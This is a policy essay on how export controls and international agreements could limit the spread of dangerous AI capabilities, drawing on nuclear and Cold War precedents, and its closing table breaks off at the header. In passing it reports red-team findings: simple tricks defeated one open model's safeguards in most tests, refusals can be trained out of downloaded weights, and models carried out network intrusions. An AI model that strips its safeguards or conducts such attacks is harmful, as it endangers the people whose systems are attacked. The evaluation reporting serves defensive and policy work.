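# International AI safety agreements as a means of limiting the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

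## Dangerous capabilities, their spread and the two kinds of response

International AI safety agreements are binding or non-binding commitments between states about how developers build, secure, release or supply dangerous AI. They could be used to keep the most harmful AI capabilities from spreading to more people. States can also act alone to limit that spread by refusing to export the technology. The United States, for example, bars exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, its main competitor in AI. Could agreed safety rules limit the spread of dangerous capabilities, and how would they work alongside export restrictions meant to win a race?

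### Making and copying a frontier model

The leading AI systems are general-purpose, so the same system can write software, answer questions about chemistry and plan a journey. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A model drops behind the frontier when better ones appear, but it keeps its capabilities.

Such a system is built around a neural network, a program that passes its input through many layers of simple arithmetic. Each connection between the layers has a numerical strength, called a weight. Developers start with random weights and give the network a stretch of text with the continuation hidden. The network predicts the continuation, and a learning algorithm compares the prediction with the real text and shifts every weight slightly to improve the prediction. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights have absorbed much of what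 was in the text. This first stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model with selected examples and with rewards for good answers.

Developing a model takes data, algorithms and compute, the computing power that developers use to train or run it. They measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight for each word-fragment of training text. Training a model with a trillion weights on 20 trillion fragments would then take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³, or about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. One modern chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 9,500 years to do this,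 and 40,000 such chips would need about three months. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Training produces a file containing the model's weights. At two bytes a weight, the trillion weights in this example take up two terabytes, which fit on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under five hours. Copying the file requires none of the chips, text or engineers needed to train the model. Anyone who has the file can run the model or alter it, for instance with further training that stops it from refusing harmful requests. Some developers release an open-weight model by putting the file online for anyone to download, and they cannot recall it afterwards.

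Running a model of this size requires a server with several advanced chips, but a user can rent those in a distant data centre over a network (remote access) for a tiny fraction of what the training cost. A developer can also copy part of a stronger model's ability without having its weights, by training another model on its outputs (distillation).

### Dangerous capability, spread and advance

A dangerous capability is something an AI system can do that would let its user, or the system itself, cause very large harm. The usual examples are serious help with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, also lists deception, political strategy and a system's ability to spread copies of itself. Its definition covers harm from malicious people, from systems whose goals differ from those of their makers, and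 from malfunction. A capability counts as dangerous whatever its user intends, so the category includes skills with legitimate uses, such as finding holes in a bank's software, which can help the bank as well as a thief.

The quality of the evidence depends on the kind of harm. For biology, much of it is indirect. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues find it hard to say how much the need for materials still limits such people. The evidence on cyberattacks includes direct tests. On 1 December 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, told organisations to reassess their risk. It issued *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) because two AI models had solved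 the hardest hacking test of the AI Security Institute, a British government body that evaluates models. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the testers had planted no flaw for the models to find.

That result is a case of advance, because those who already led gained something more powerful. Proliferation, by contrast, is the spread of a dangerous capability to more states, firms, groups or individuals, and it can continue even if the leaders stop advancing. The term comes from nuclear policy, but the comparison fails in one respect. A state must produce or obtain more fissile material for each additional bomb, whereas each additional holder of a model's weights needs only a copy of the file.

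A week before it warned about advances in AI capabilities, the NCSC had described their spread. In its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), three officials reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets a model plan and carry out an intrusion step by step. Security testers originally built these frameworks to probe their own defences. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) quotes the officials as saying that attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models without permission. Johnson also relates a case from the security company CrowdStrike, in which an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave a model only rudimentary instructions to find a way in. Ninety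 minutes later, the model had found and exploited a flaw in a database.

Most of these attacks do not meet the definition of a dangerous capability. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the officials stressed that none of the weaknesses was new, that ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks, and that the tools gave the typical attacker no new kind of ability. The changes were in speed, persistence and price. Still, the attackers did not have to train a frontier model or get permission from anyone who had. If an open-weight model one day offers serious help with a pathogen, people with worse aims could obtain that model in the same way.

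How soon that might happen depends on how far the models anyone can download lag behind the leading ones. In late 2025, Bengio and colleagues estimated the lag at less than a year. It is shorter on some cyber tasks. A 2026 commentary in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, cites an independent evaluation that compared Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model from late January, with two American frontier models from the preceding November and December. Kimi performed competitively on structured security tasks but was weaker at discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities. Because capabilities spread from the leading developers to others after a delay, limiting how far the leaders go would in time also limit what others can obtain. Limiting spread alone would not stop the leaders from developing more dangerous capabilities.

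### Three kinds of recipient

Non-state groups, from terrorist networks and criminal gangs to lone individuals, could not train a frontier model themselves, so they depend on what others have made. Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, the lead essay in an exchange between American and Chinese specialists, describes "malicious uplift", in which small groups with no expertise may gain abilities that only advanced militaries used to have. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) treats the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism as depending on how often groups attempt an attack, how often they succeed and how severe the result is. AI might increase the number of attempts by reducing the knowledge needed for planning, or raise the success rate by improving execution.

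Such groups have repeatedly tried to use biological weapons and have mostly failed so far, because the weapons are hard to build and handle. A capable AI model could make both tasks easier. There would then be little other protection against such attacks, because a group without territory has little to fear from retaliation and cannot sign a treaty.

Few other states could train a frontier model, but many could run one, and a government with a hostile neighbour may want to. A more common problem is weak government. Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese specialists who reply to Chan, points out that many developing countries lack the regulators and police to deal with the AI-enabled crime and disinformation they face. Qi also objects to rules that only contain the technology, arguing that they would widen the gap between rich and poor countries. This objection matters in practice because newcomers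 have no reason to join an agreement that treats them all as threats.

Another possible recipient is a rival great power, which for the United States means China. The fear is that an army or intelligence service with better AI might shift the balance of power irreversibly. But a great power has its own laboratories, so withholding the technology can delay it and probably cannot do much more. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, expected Chinese models soon to have cyber abilities comparable to those of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, two American frontier models. A great power also has banks and power grids that could be attacked, so it has its own reasons to keep such cyber abilities away from criminals and terrorists.

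The rival is also the partner that any effort against non-state groups would need. According to Chan, American and Chinese laboratories make the vast majority of the world's top models, and if only one country insists on safeguards, malicious users will go to whichever models have the fewest, a practice Chan calls "safety arbitrage". Strict rules in one country would do little about a terrorist who downloads a model from the other.

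The three groups also overlap. Qi doubts that commitments between governments could suffice, because companies, cloud services and open-source tools cross borders. Some evidence supports Qi's view. According to Martin, the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of the frameworks in the NCSC's November warning.

### Refusing to sell and agreeing on rules

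An export control is a law that requires a government licence to send goods, software or technical knowledge on a published list to a foreign user. Officials consider what the item can do, who will use it and for what, then grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. The supplying state can do this alone, without the buyer's agreement. The method suits physical goods that few companies make, such as advanced chips, but it can do very little about a file that is already on the internet. Export controls also differ in purpose. A nonproliferation control applies to any recipient without agreed safeguards and lifts once they are in place, while a competitive export restriction is meant to keep a named rival behind, even if that rival adopts safeguards.

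Safety agreements take several forms, which differ in how tightly they bind the parties. The loosest is a declaration, a statement of shared belief or intent. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, governments recognised that frontier AI brings particular safety risks. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports a similar understanding between the two presidents that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. A voluntary code describes conduct in more detail. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example, undertake to track and report serious incidents. In a supplier arrangement, the states that produce a sensitive technology form a group to coordinate the conditions on which they sell it, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear equipment. A treaty legally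 binds its parties.

A legally binding treaty can still fail, and much depends on verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), these inspectors, satellites and signals intelligence together kept the odds of undetected proliferation low for much of the post-Cold War period. The Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable system. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor to the exchange with Chan, thinks AI will resemble the biological case more than the nuclear one, because computers and laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier.

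Export controls and safety agreements can support each other. A supplier arrangement, for example, is an agreement about export controls. The two are harder to combine when the restricted state is also the one whose signature matters most. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI developer Anthropic, called for slower AI development worldwide. He wanted the United States to keep advanced chips from China, but also thought that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the Chinese foreign ministry responded by complaining about fearmongering and "vicious competition", and the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a Cold War playbook. President Trump had warned that regulating AI would help China overtake the United States.

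One way round this is to discuss the two subjects separately. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) advises the two governments to exchange technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks and weapons-related misuse, and to leave export controls and open-source policy out of the talks. This would make talks easier to start, but they would not cover chips and open-weight models, two of the main ways dangerous capabilities could spread.

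## How dangerous capabilities reach new hands

A group that wants a dangerous capability can build a model that has it or copy an existing one. Building a model requires chips, which the group can buy or rent, and training methods, which it can learn from others or work out alone. Copying means downloading published weights, stealing unpublished weights or training a model on a stronger model's answers. These routes differ in price, in how easy they are to detect and in whether anyone could undo the transfer.

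### Chips, bought and rented

Whoever buys advanced chips can train and run any model on them for as long as the hardware lasts. One chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000 chips to finish in that time. At an assumed $30,000 each, the chips would cost nearly a billion dollars, not counting the building and power supply.

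A purchase of tens of thousands of chips is hard to hide, because the data centre that holds them draws as much electricity as a town. A thousand chips are easier to hide, because they fill only about 125 eight-chip servers, which a smuggler could order through several front companies. A supplier can refuse further sales but cannot take back chips already in a foreign data centre.

The world's existing AI chips are very unevenly distributed between countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, report that 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. China's share is still many times what the run above needs. But old chips make up a smaller share of the world's total each year, because the capacity that manufacturers add each quarter doubles about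 every nine months.

A customer can also rent the same computing power remotely instead of buying the chips. The run takes about 69 million chip-hours, or roughly $140 million at an assumed $2 an hour. The cloud company knows the account, the payment and the number of chips in use, but usually not what the customer is computing. Unlike a chip seller, it can cut the customer off at any time. This only prevents future use, because a customer who has finished training may already have copied the weights elsewhere.

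### Weights, published and stolen

Open-weight models are by far the cheapest route for anyone without a training budget, since the user pays only to run the model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, tested one for its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its staff downloaded GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, from a public website and ran it on cloud servers, as any recipient could.

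Running costs are low. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The model has to break in through a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert some 20 hours. One long attempt cost about $85 with either of two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

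The developer of a closed model can watch how people use it, block dangerous requests, ban users and withdraw the model. The developer loses these safeguards when it publishes the weights, because they all depend on controlling access. The model's training to refuse remains, but CAISI found this patchy in Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop an exploit, a program that uses a software flaw to take control of a machine. Z.ai's next model did worse in the tests reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). Simple tricks got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's result is consistent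 with theirs. Both sets of tests also understate the problem, because they used only prompts, whereas someone who holds the weights can edit the refusals out.

An October 2026 experiment, summarised in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, gives an idea of what such a user could do. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 worked backwards from these fixes to the flaws and built working one-click attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders can run the same model to find flaws in their own software.

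Everyone can see an open release happen. Nobody can see who runs the copies afterwards, and the developer cannot recall them.

Theft yields the same kind of file as an open release, and sometimes a more capable model, since leading laboratories do not always release their best ones, as Epoch AI points out. The thief has to break into the developer's systems or bribe an employee. The developer may never notice, because the original file stays in place. A file's size gives some protection. The two-terabyte file in the earlier example would take about 18 days to copy over a connection that the developer has limited to ten megabits a second, and a security team has a fair chance of spotting a transfer that long. A thief who keeps the weights private adds only one new holder, but posting them online has the same effect as an open release.

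### Training on a stronger model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Laboratories routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model without permission.

The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), which accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary heavy customer might reach. Assuming an average of 2,000 word-fragments per exchange, the total is 32 billion, under 0.2 percent of the 20 trillion in the earlier training example. Distillation on this scale could supply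 a great deal of material for refining a model, but it could not replace the first stage of training, so a firm that relies on it still needs chips and a decent model of its own. At an assumed $25 per million fragments, the answers would cost less than a million dollars.

Anthropic can see from its logs which accounts broke its terms and what they asked, but outsiders cannot check those logs, and the company competes with all three firms. Anthropic also cannot tell from the logs how much the answers improved the Chinese models, because that depends on what the three firms did with them. There is therefore a fairly good case that large-scale extraction took place, but a much weaker one that it explains China's progress.

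The White House made the same charge in a memorandum of 23 April 2026. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, quotes its claim that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on select tests. Lebovic replies that this was true a few months earlier but is no longer consistently true, and gives the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Z.ai, which made GLM-5.1, is not among the three firms that Anthropic named in February.

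Results for Kimi K3, from Moonshot, fit the memorandum better. In July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. The most capable models gained full control in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. That is plausible, since closed models often block exploit work, which leaves a distiller without those answers to copy. But GLM-5.2 also gained full control in none, and a laboratory with less compute might fail at the hardest tasks even if it had copied no one.

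A developer can close the accounts once it recognises the pattern, but it cannot take back the answers, and the model trained on them keeps the capabilities it gained.

### Ideas, staff and rediscovery

A better training method may be simple enough to explain over lunch. It can reach a competitor through a published paper, a careless conversation or a new employee, who also knows which failed experiments not to repeat. The competitor can then do more with the chips it has, perhaps at no more than the cost of a salary. Colleagues can see that someone has changed jobs, but hardly anyone can see what that person passes on, and nobody can take the knowledge back from the new employer.

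Some developers rediscover dangerous capabilities through their own research, without a leak. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* (2026) argues that the simplest explanation for the model's strength is that "Z.ai is very good at what they do", and points to a line of models going back to March 2021. The company also has money. CAISI puts its 2025 revenue at $105 million, doubling every year since 2022, and its market value at about $65 billion in July 2026, up from $7 billion at its stock-market debut in January. Rediscovery costs more than any other route, because the developer pays for the research as well as the training. Outsiders also have the least control over it. They may notice the data centres and read the papers, but refusing to share cannot stop a developer that was not relying on them. The leading developers also help a little without meaning to, since their success shows others which lines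 of research are worth funding.

A developer can combine these routes, for example by reproducing published methods on rented chips and then improving the resulting model with distilled answers. This makes it hard to tell how much any single route contributed, though their combined effect is easier to measure.

### How far open-weight models lag

Researchers usually measure how far open-weight models lag by the age of the leading closed model that the best open-weight model now matches. They compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six if the open-weight model's estimated score must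 exceed the older leader's. On the index, the open-weight models trailed by 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found an average lag of three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a more recent figure. It uses a different index and counts the days since the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a stronger open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date.

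CAISI found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its method comes from school testing, where examiners estimate how able the students are and how hard the questions are from the same answer sheets. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

CAISI (2026) concluded in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty on one scale. A model succeeds half the time when its ability equals the task's difficulty, and every additional 400 points of ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro was 460 points behind GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

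DeepSeek's own figures had put its model level with systems only two months old. Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to public benchmarks, so CAISI included some that it had never published, and DeepSeek's model did worse on them. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI acknowledges the same bias in its own estimate. The lag also varies by model, and CAISI placed GLM-5.2 only six months behind overall. About six months seems a reasonable working estimate for general ability, with Raschka's three months near the lower end of the range. All these figures compare released models, so open models are probably further behind those that laboratories keep private.

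Measurements of the lag agree more closely for cyberattacks. AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and found that GLM-5.2 did as well as the best models released four months before it. CAISI also found a lag of four months. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Overall, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

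Open-weight models can become more dangerous even if their lag behind closed models stays the same, because their capabilities keep rising. In "The Last Ones", a 32-step test of attacking a network, GLM-5.2 completed 11 steps on average. A month later, Kimi K3 averaged 17 and took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. The network has no active defenders, so these results apply to small and poorly protected systems. On 8 December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's newer model matched a closed model from June on three networks with stronger defences. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had been public since November, so the lag was about five months.

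Defenders can use those months. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave the model only to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues describe as similarly good at building exploits, was available by September. These examples don't measure the lag in biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results.

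### Why denial only delays

Suppose that nobody publishes, steals or distils anything, and that outsiders have to train a model themselves with limited compute. They will still get there, because better methods keep reducing the amount of compute a given capability requires. If the capability needs C₀ FLOP today and efficiency improves by a factor g each year, it will need C₀/gᵗ after t years. Outsiders who can muster Cmax succeed when the two amounts are equal, which gives

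delay = ln(C₀/Cmax) / ln(g) years.

Suppose, for illustration, that C₀ is the run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips, and that outsiders are limited to 1,000 such chips for the same 90 days. They have 1/32 of the compute, so with g = 3 the delay is ln(32)/ln(3), or about 3.2 years. The delay depends heavily on g. It is five years if g is 2 and a little over two years if g is 5.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of the outsiders' compute, cutting them from 1,000 chips to 100 adds only 2.1 years, though it is presumably much harder than holding them to 1,000. One stolen method that halves the compute needed shortens the delay by more than seven months. If the outsiders' own supply of compute doubles every year, the original delay of 3.2 years shrinks to 1.9.

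Epoch AI's data allow a rough estimate of g. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in December 2024 with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a sixth as much. Over 21 months, that implies a g of at least 2.8. One pair of models from two different companies is weak evidence, but it makes g = 3 plausible.

A newer pair of models suggests that the formula can greatly overestimate the delay. Epoch AI estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5, a figure it labels speculative, and 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, about an eleventh as much. With g = 3, the formula gives a wait of 2.2 years, but Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5, with a score inside GPT-5's margin of error. Tuning to public benchmarks may account for some of this. GPT-5 also probably used more compute than its abilities required, and Moonshot probably built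 on earlier work. The formula describes outsiders who work alone, but real ones can read papers, study open-weight models and distil closed ones.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater compute efficiency. The "access effect" makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, and the "performance effect" lets a given budget buy more performance. In their model, the developer with the most compute reaches a capability first, and by the time a developer with a moderate budget reaches it, the leader has moved on to something stronger. Efficiency therefore spreads existing capabilities without necessarily closing the gap. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had already drawn the same distinction for training data, and Pilz, Heim and Brown applied it to compute.

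Later measurements fit this picture fairly well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics chip matched frontier performance within a year, so the access effect applies to running a model as well as training one. Open-weight models have stayed a few months behind the leading models while both have improved. The leading developers will therefore usually encounter a new danger first and have some time to prepare others for it. Limits on compute can lengthen that time, but an open release of the leading model would end it at once.

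### Which instruments reach which routes

Export controls mainly restrict chips, so they slow rediscovery, which needs chips. The copying routes depend mostly on how well companies guard their models and what developers choose to publish. A government can regulate both among its own developers, but it needs an agreement to influence developers in other countries. The table shows how export controls, company measures and commitments between states apply to each route.

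| Route | Export control | Company measures | Safety agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying or smuggling chips | Strong against large orders, weaker against small smuggled batches | Sellers check buyers and trace shipments | Chip-producing states apply the same conditions of sale |
| Remote access | Works only if the law covers rented computing | Cloud companies verify customers and cut off misuse | States require the same customer checks, so that users cannot switch country |
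| Open weights | Might stop a future release at home, useless once the file is online | Developers test before release and withhold dangerous models | States with frontier developers adopt common release rules |
| Theft of weights | Does not deter a thief | Restricted access, slow outgoing connections, staff vetting | States set minimum security standards |
| Distillation | Weak, because answers pass through ordinary accounts | Developers detect and close accounts and warn one another | States forbid unauthorised distillation, though breaches are hard to prove |
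| Algorithms and staff | Can cover unpublished knowledge, but not published papers | Secrecy and limits on who knows what | States agree to keep the most dangerous methods unpublished |
| Independent rediscovery | Delays it by limiting compute | None available to outsiders | The discoverer's own government accepts limits |

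## Export controls against spread and export controls against a rival

A nonproliferation control and a competitive export restriction can cover the same machine and use the same licence form. The licensing decision depends on the buyer's safeguards under a nonproliferation control and on the buyer's identity under a competitive restriction. Under a pure nonproliferation control, officials would therefore refuse an ally that lacks safeguards and approve a rival that has them. This distinction does not rely on motives, which officials can hide and which often differ among the ministries behind one rule.

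### Four tests

Few export controls are aimed purely at spread or purely at a rival, but four tests show which kind a control is closer to. The easiest is whether the rule sets a condition or names countries. A ban on sales to any state with uninspected reactors sets a condition, which suggests a control against spread, while a ban on sales to the Soviet bloc names a rival. This test can mislead, because a government can write a condition that only one country fails to meet, or name a country because it has just expelled its inspectors.

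Whether the target could gain access by adopting safeguards is a more revealing question. If it could, the rule should specify which safeguards are enough and who judges them, because a vague promise to reconsider gives the target nothing to work towards.

The remaining tests are whether the target could join the group that sets the rule and whether the suppliers accept limits themselves. A target that joined would gain a say in the conditions and a duty to impose them on others. Suppliers that accept limits show that they fear the capability itself, not only who acquires it next. A control can do well on one test and badly on another, as the Cold War controls did.

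### CoCom, and the Soviet Union as target and partner

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) existed to keep strategic technology from the communist states. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, describes how it worked. Seven Western states started it in January 1950, and by 1953 it had 15 members, including Japan. It had no treaty and no power of enforcement, and its decisions had to be unanimous. Members kept one list of munitions, one of atomic energy items and one of industrial goods with military potential, such as jet engines and computers. Members refused to export listed items to communist countries unless every member agreed to an exception.

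Members often granted exceptions. In 1977 they approved 836 of 1,087 requests and rejected 31, of which the United States had objected to 30. They considered the item's specifications, its intended use and whether the buyer could get it elsewhere. Intended use therefore mattered in individual cases, but the Soviet Union could not get off the target list by opening its factories to inspectors.

Access instead changed with politics. China faced tighter controls than the Soviet Union until 1957. According to the National Academies, CoCom's members stopped allowing exceptions for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan, and in the 1980s they relaxed the rules for China, which had become a counterweight to Moscow. CoCom was therefore a competitive restriction by all four tests. Some members thought that allies also used it to compete with each other. French officials complained to the Office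 of Technology Assessment that members would block an ally's sale until they had a similar product of their own to offer.

CoCom's best-known failure involved machines for making submarine propellers. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) recounts how a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba sold the Soviet Union four computer-controlled milling machines in 1981. They could cut smoother propellers, which make submarines quieter. The subsidiary told Japan's trade ministry that the machines were a simpler, permitted model, and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg gave a similar false account of the computers that controlled them. Both governments approved the exports. The sale was worth about $17 million. Estimates of the damage to the US Navy were highly uncertain, ranging from $1 billion to $100 billion.

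The Soviet Union was a partner in controlling nuclear exports. In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The next year seven suppliers began meeting in London to agree on conditions of sale: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. All of them except the Soviet Union belonged to CoCom. Reactors were on CoCom's atomic energy list, so American officials restricted reactor sales to the Soviet Union while discussing with Soviet officials how both countries should sell reactors to others. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) points out that the two superpowers also competed for those customers.

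The partnership was possible because neither superpower wanted more nuclear-armed states and neither had to help the other build its arsenal. It is a good precedent for combining rivalry with nonproliferation, but a limited one for AI, because an advanced chip would be relevant to both. CoCom's disputes were mostly about computers and other industrial goods, while the London talks were about reactors and fuel.

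### The nuclear treaty and its suppliers

The London suppliers built on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967. Article I forbids them to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or to help other states make them. Article III.2 bans every party from supplying fissile material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material is under safeguards, which are audits and inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Article IV affirms a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge.

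The treaty thus denies states nuclear weapons but gives those that accept inspection a claim on the suppliers for peaceful nuclear technology. It puts weaker limits on the suppliers themselves. The five nuclear-weapon states keep their weapons and promise, in Article VI, only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

Article III.2 also left a gap, because it required safeguards only on the supplied material. A buyer outside the treaty could run an imported reactor under inspection and a secret one next door. In 1992 the London group, by then called the Nuclear Suppliers Group, closed the gap by requiring safeguards on all the nuclear activities of any buyer other than the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes. Members also refuse a sale if they see an unacceptable risk of diversion to weapons. The group now has 48 member governments, including Russia and China, and decides by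 consensus.

The group's clearest failure was political. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the rule that reserved nuclear exports for states with full safeguards. The group had been created in response to India's nuclear test, and India has never signed the treaty and keeps its military reactors closed to inspectors. By favouring a friendly state, the exemption made the rule somewhat more like a competitive export control.

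The treaty has failed in other ways. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how an Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The agency then confirmed the breach, but it could only report Iran to the UN Security Council, which imposed sanctions. States can also leave the treaty, as North Korea did in 2003, with limited consequences, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026).

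### Missiles, chemicals, conventional arms and non-state groups

Seven Western states founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987 to limit the spread of rockets and drones that could deliver nuclear weapons, and later extended it to those that could deliver chemical and biological weapons. Its 35 members apply a strong presumption of denial to exports of any system that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres, whoever the buyer is. The regime does not bind producers outside it. In December 2002 a Spanish warship stopped a freighter carrying 15 Scud missiles from North Korea to Yemen, but had to let it go because no law allowed anyone to seize the cargo.

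The Australia Group was formed in 1985, after Iraq had used chemical weapons made partly from ordinary imports against Iran. Its members, now 42 countries and the European Union, keep common lists of chemicals, pathogens and laboratory equipment. A member refuses an export if it suspects the goods are meant for weapons, and the others agree not to make the same sale without consulting it. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway. Japan was a member, but export controls did not apply because the cult had bought its ingredients inside the country through front companies.

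In 1996, CoCom's members replaced it with the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and general dual-use goods. The arrangement, which has 42 members, aims to prevent destabilising build-ups of arms. Members agree on lists and tell one another about some sales and refusals, but each decides for itself what to deny. Including Russia, CoCom's former target, from the start made the arrangement fairer, but also gave Russia a veto because every decision requires consensus. Wasil and colleagues recount that Russia has blocked updates to the lists since it invaded Ukraine, so other members have written new controls outside the arrangement. They cannot expel Russia, because they would need its consent and no expulsion procedure exists. CoCom could act because its members had a common opponent and, in the early years, because the United States could threaten to cut off their aid.

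UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers non-state actors, which no supplier group could admit. The Council adopted it in 2004, soon after the exposure of A.Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer whose network had sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. It requires every UN member to withhold support from non-state actors that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to adopt laws, guards and border controls against them. Denial depends on the recipient and the intended use, and a terrorist group cannot qualify by accepting inspections. The resolution relies on governments that control their territory. Investigators for the UN and the chemical weapons inspectorate concluded that Islamic State had used mustard gas in 2015 in Marea, a Syrian town in an area the government did not hold.

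| Control | Whom it names | Can safeguards earn access? | Can a target join? | Do suppliers accept limits? |
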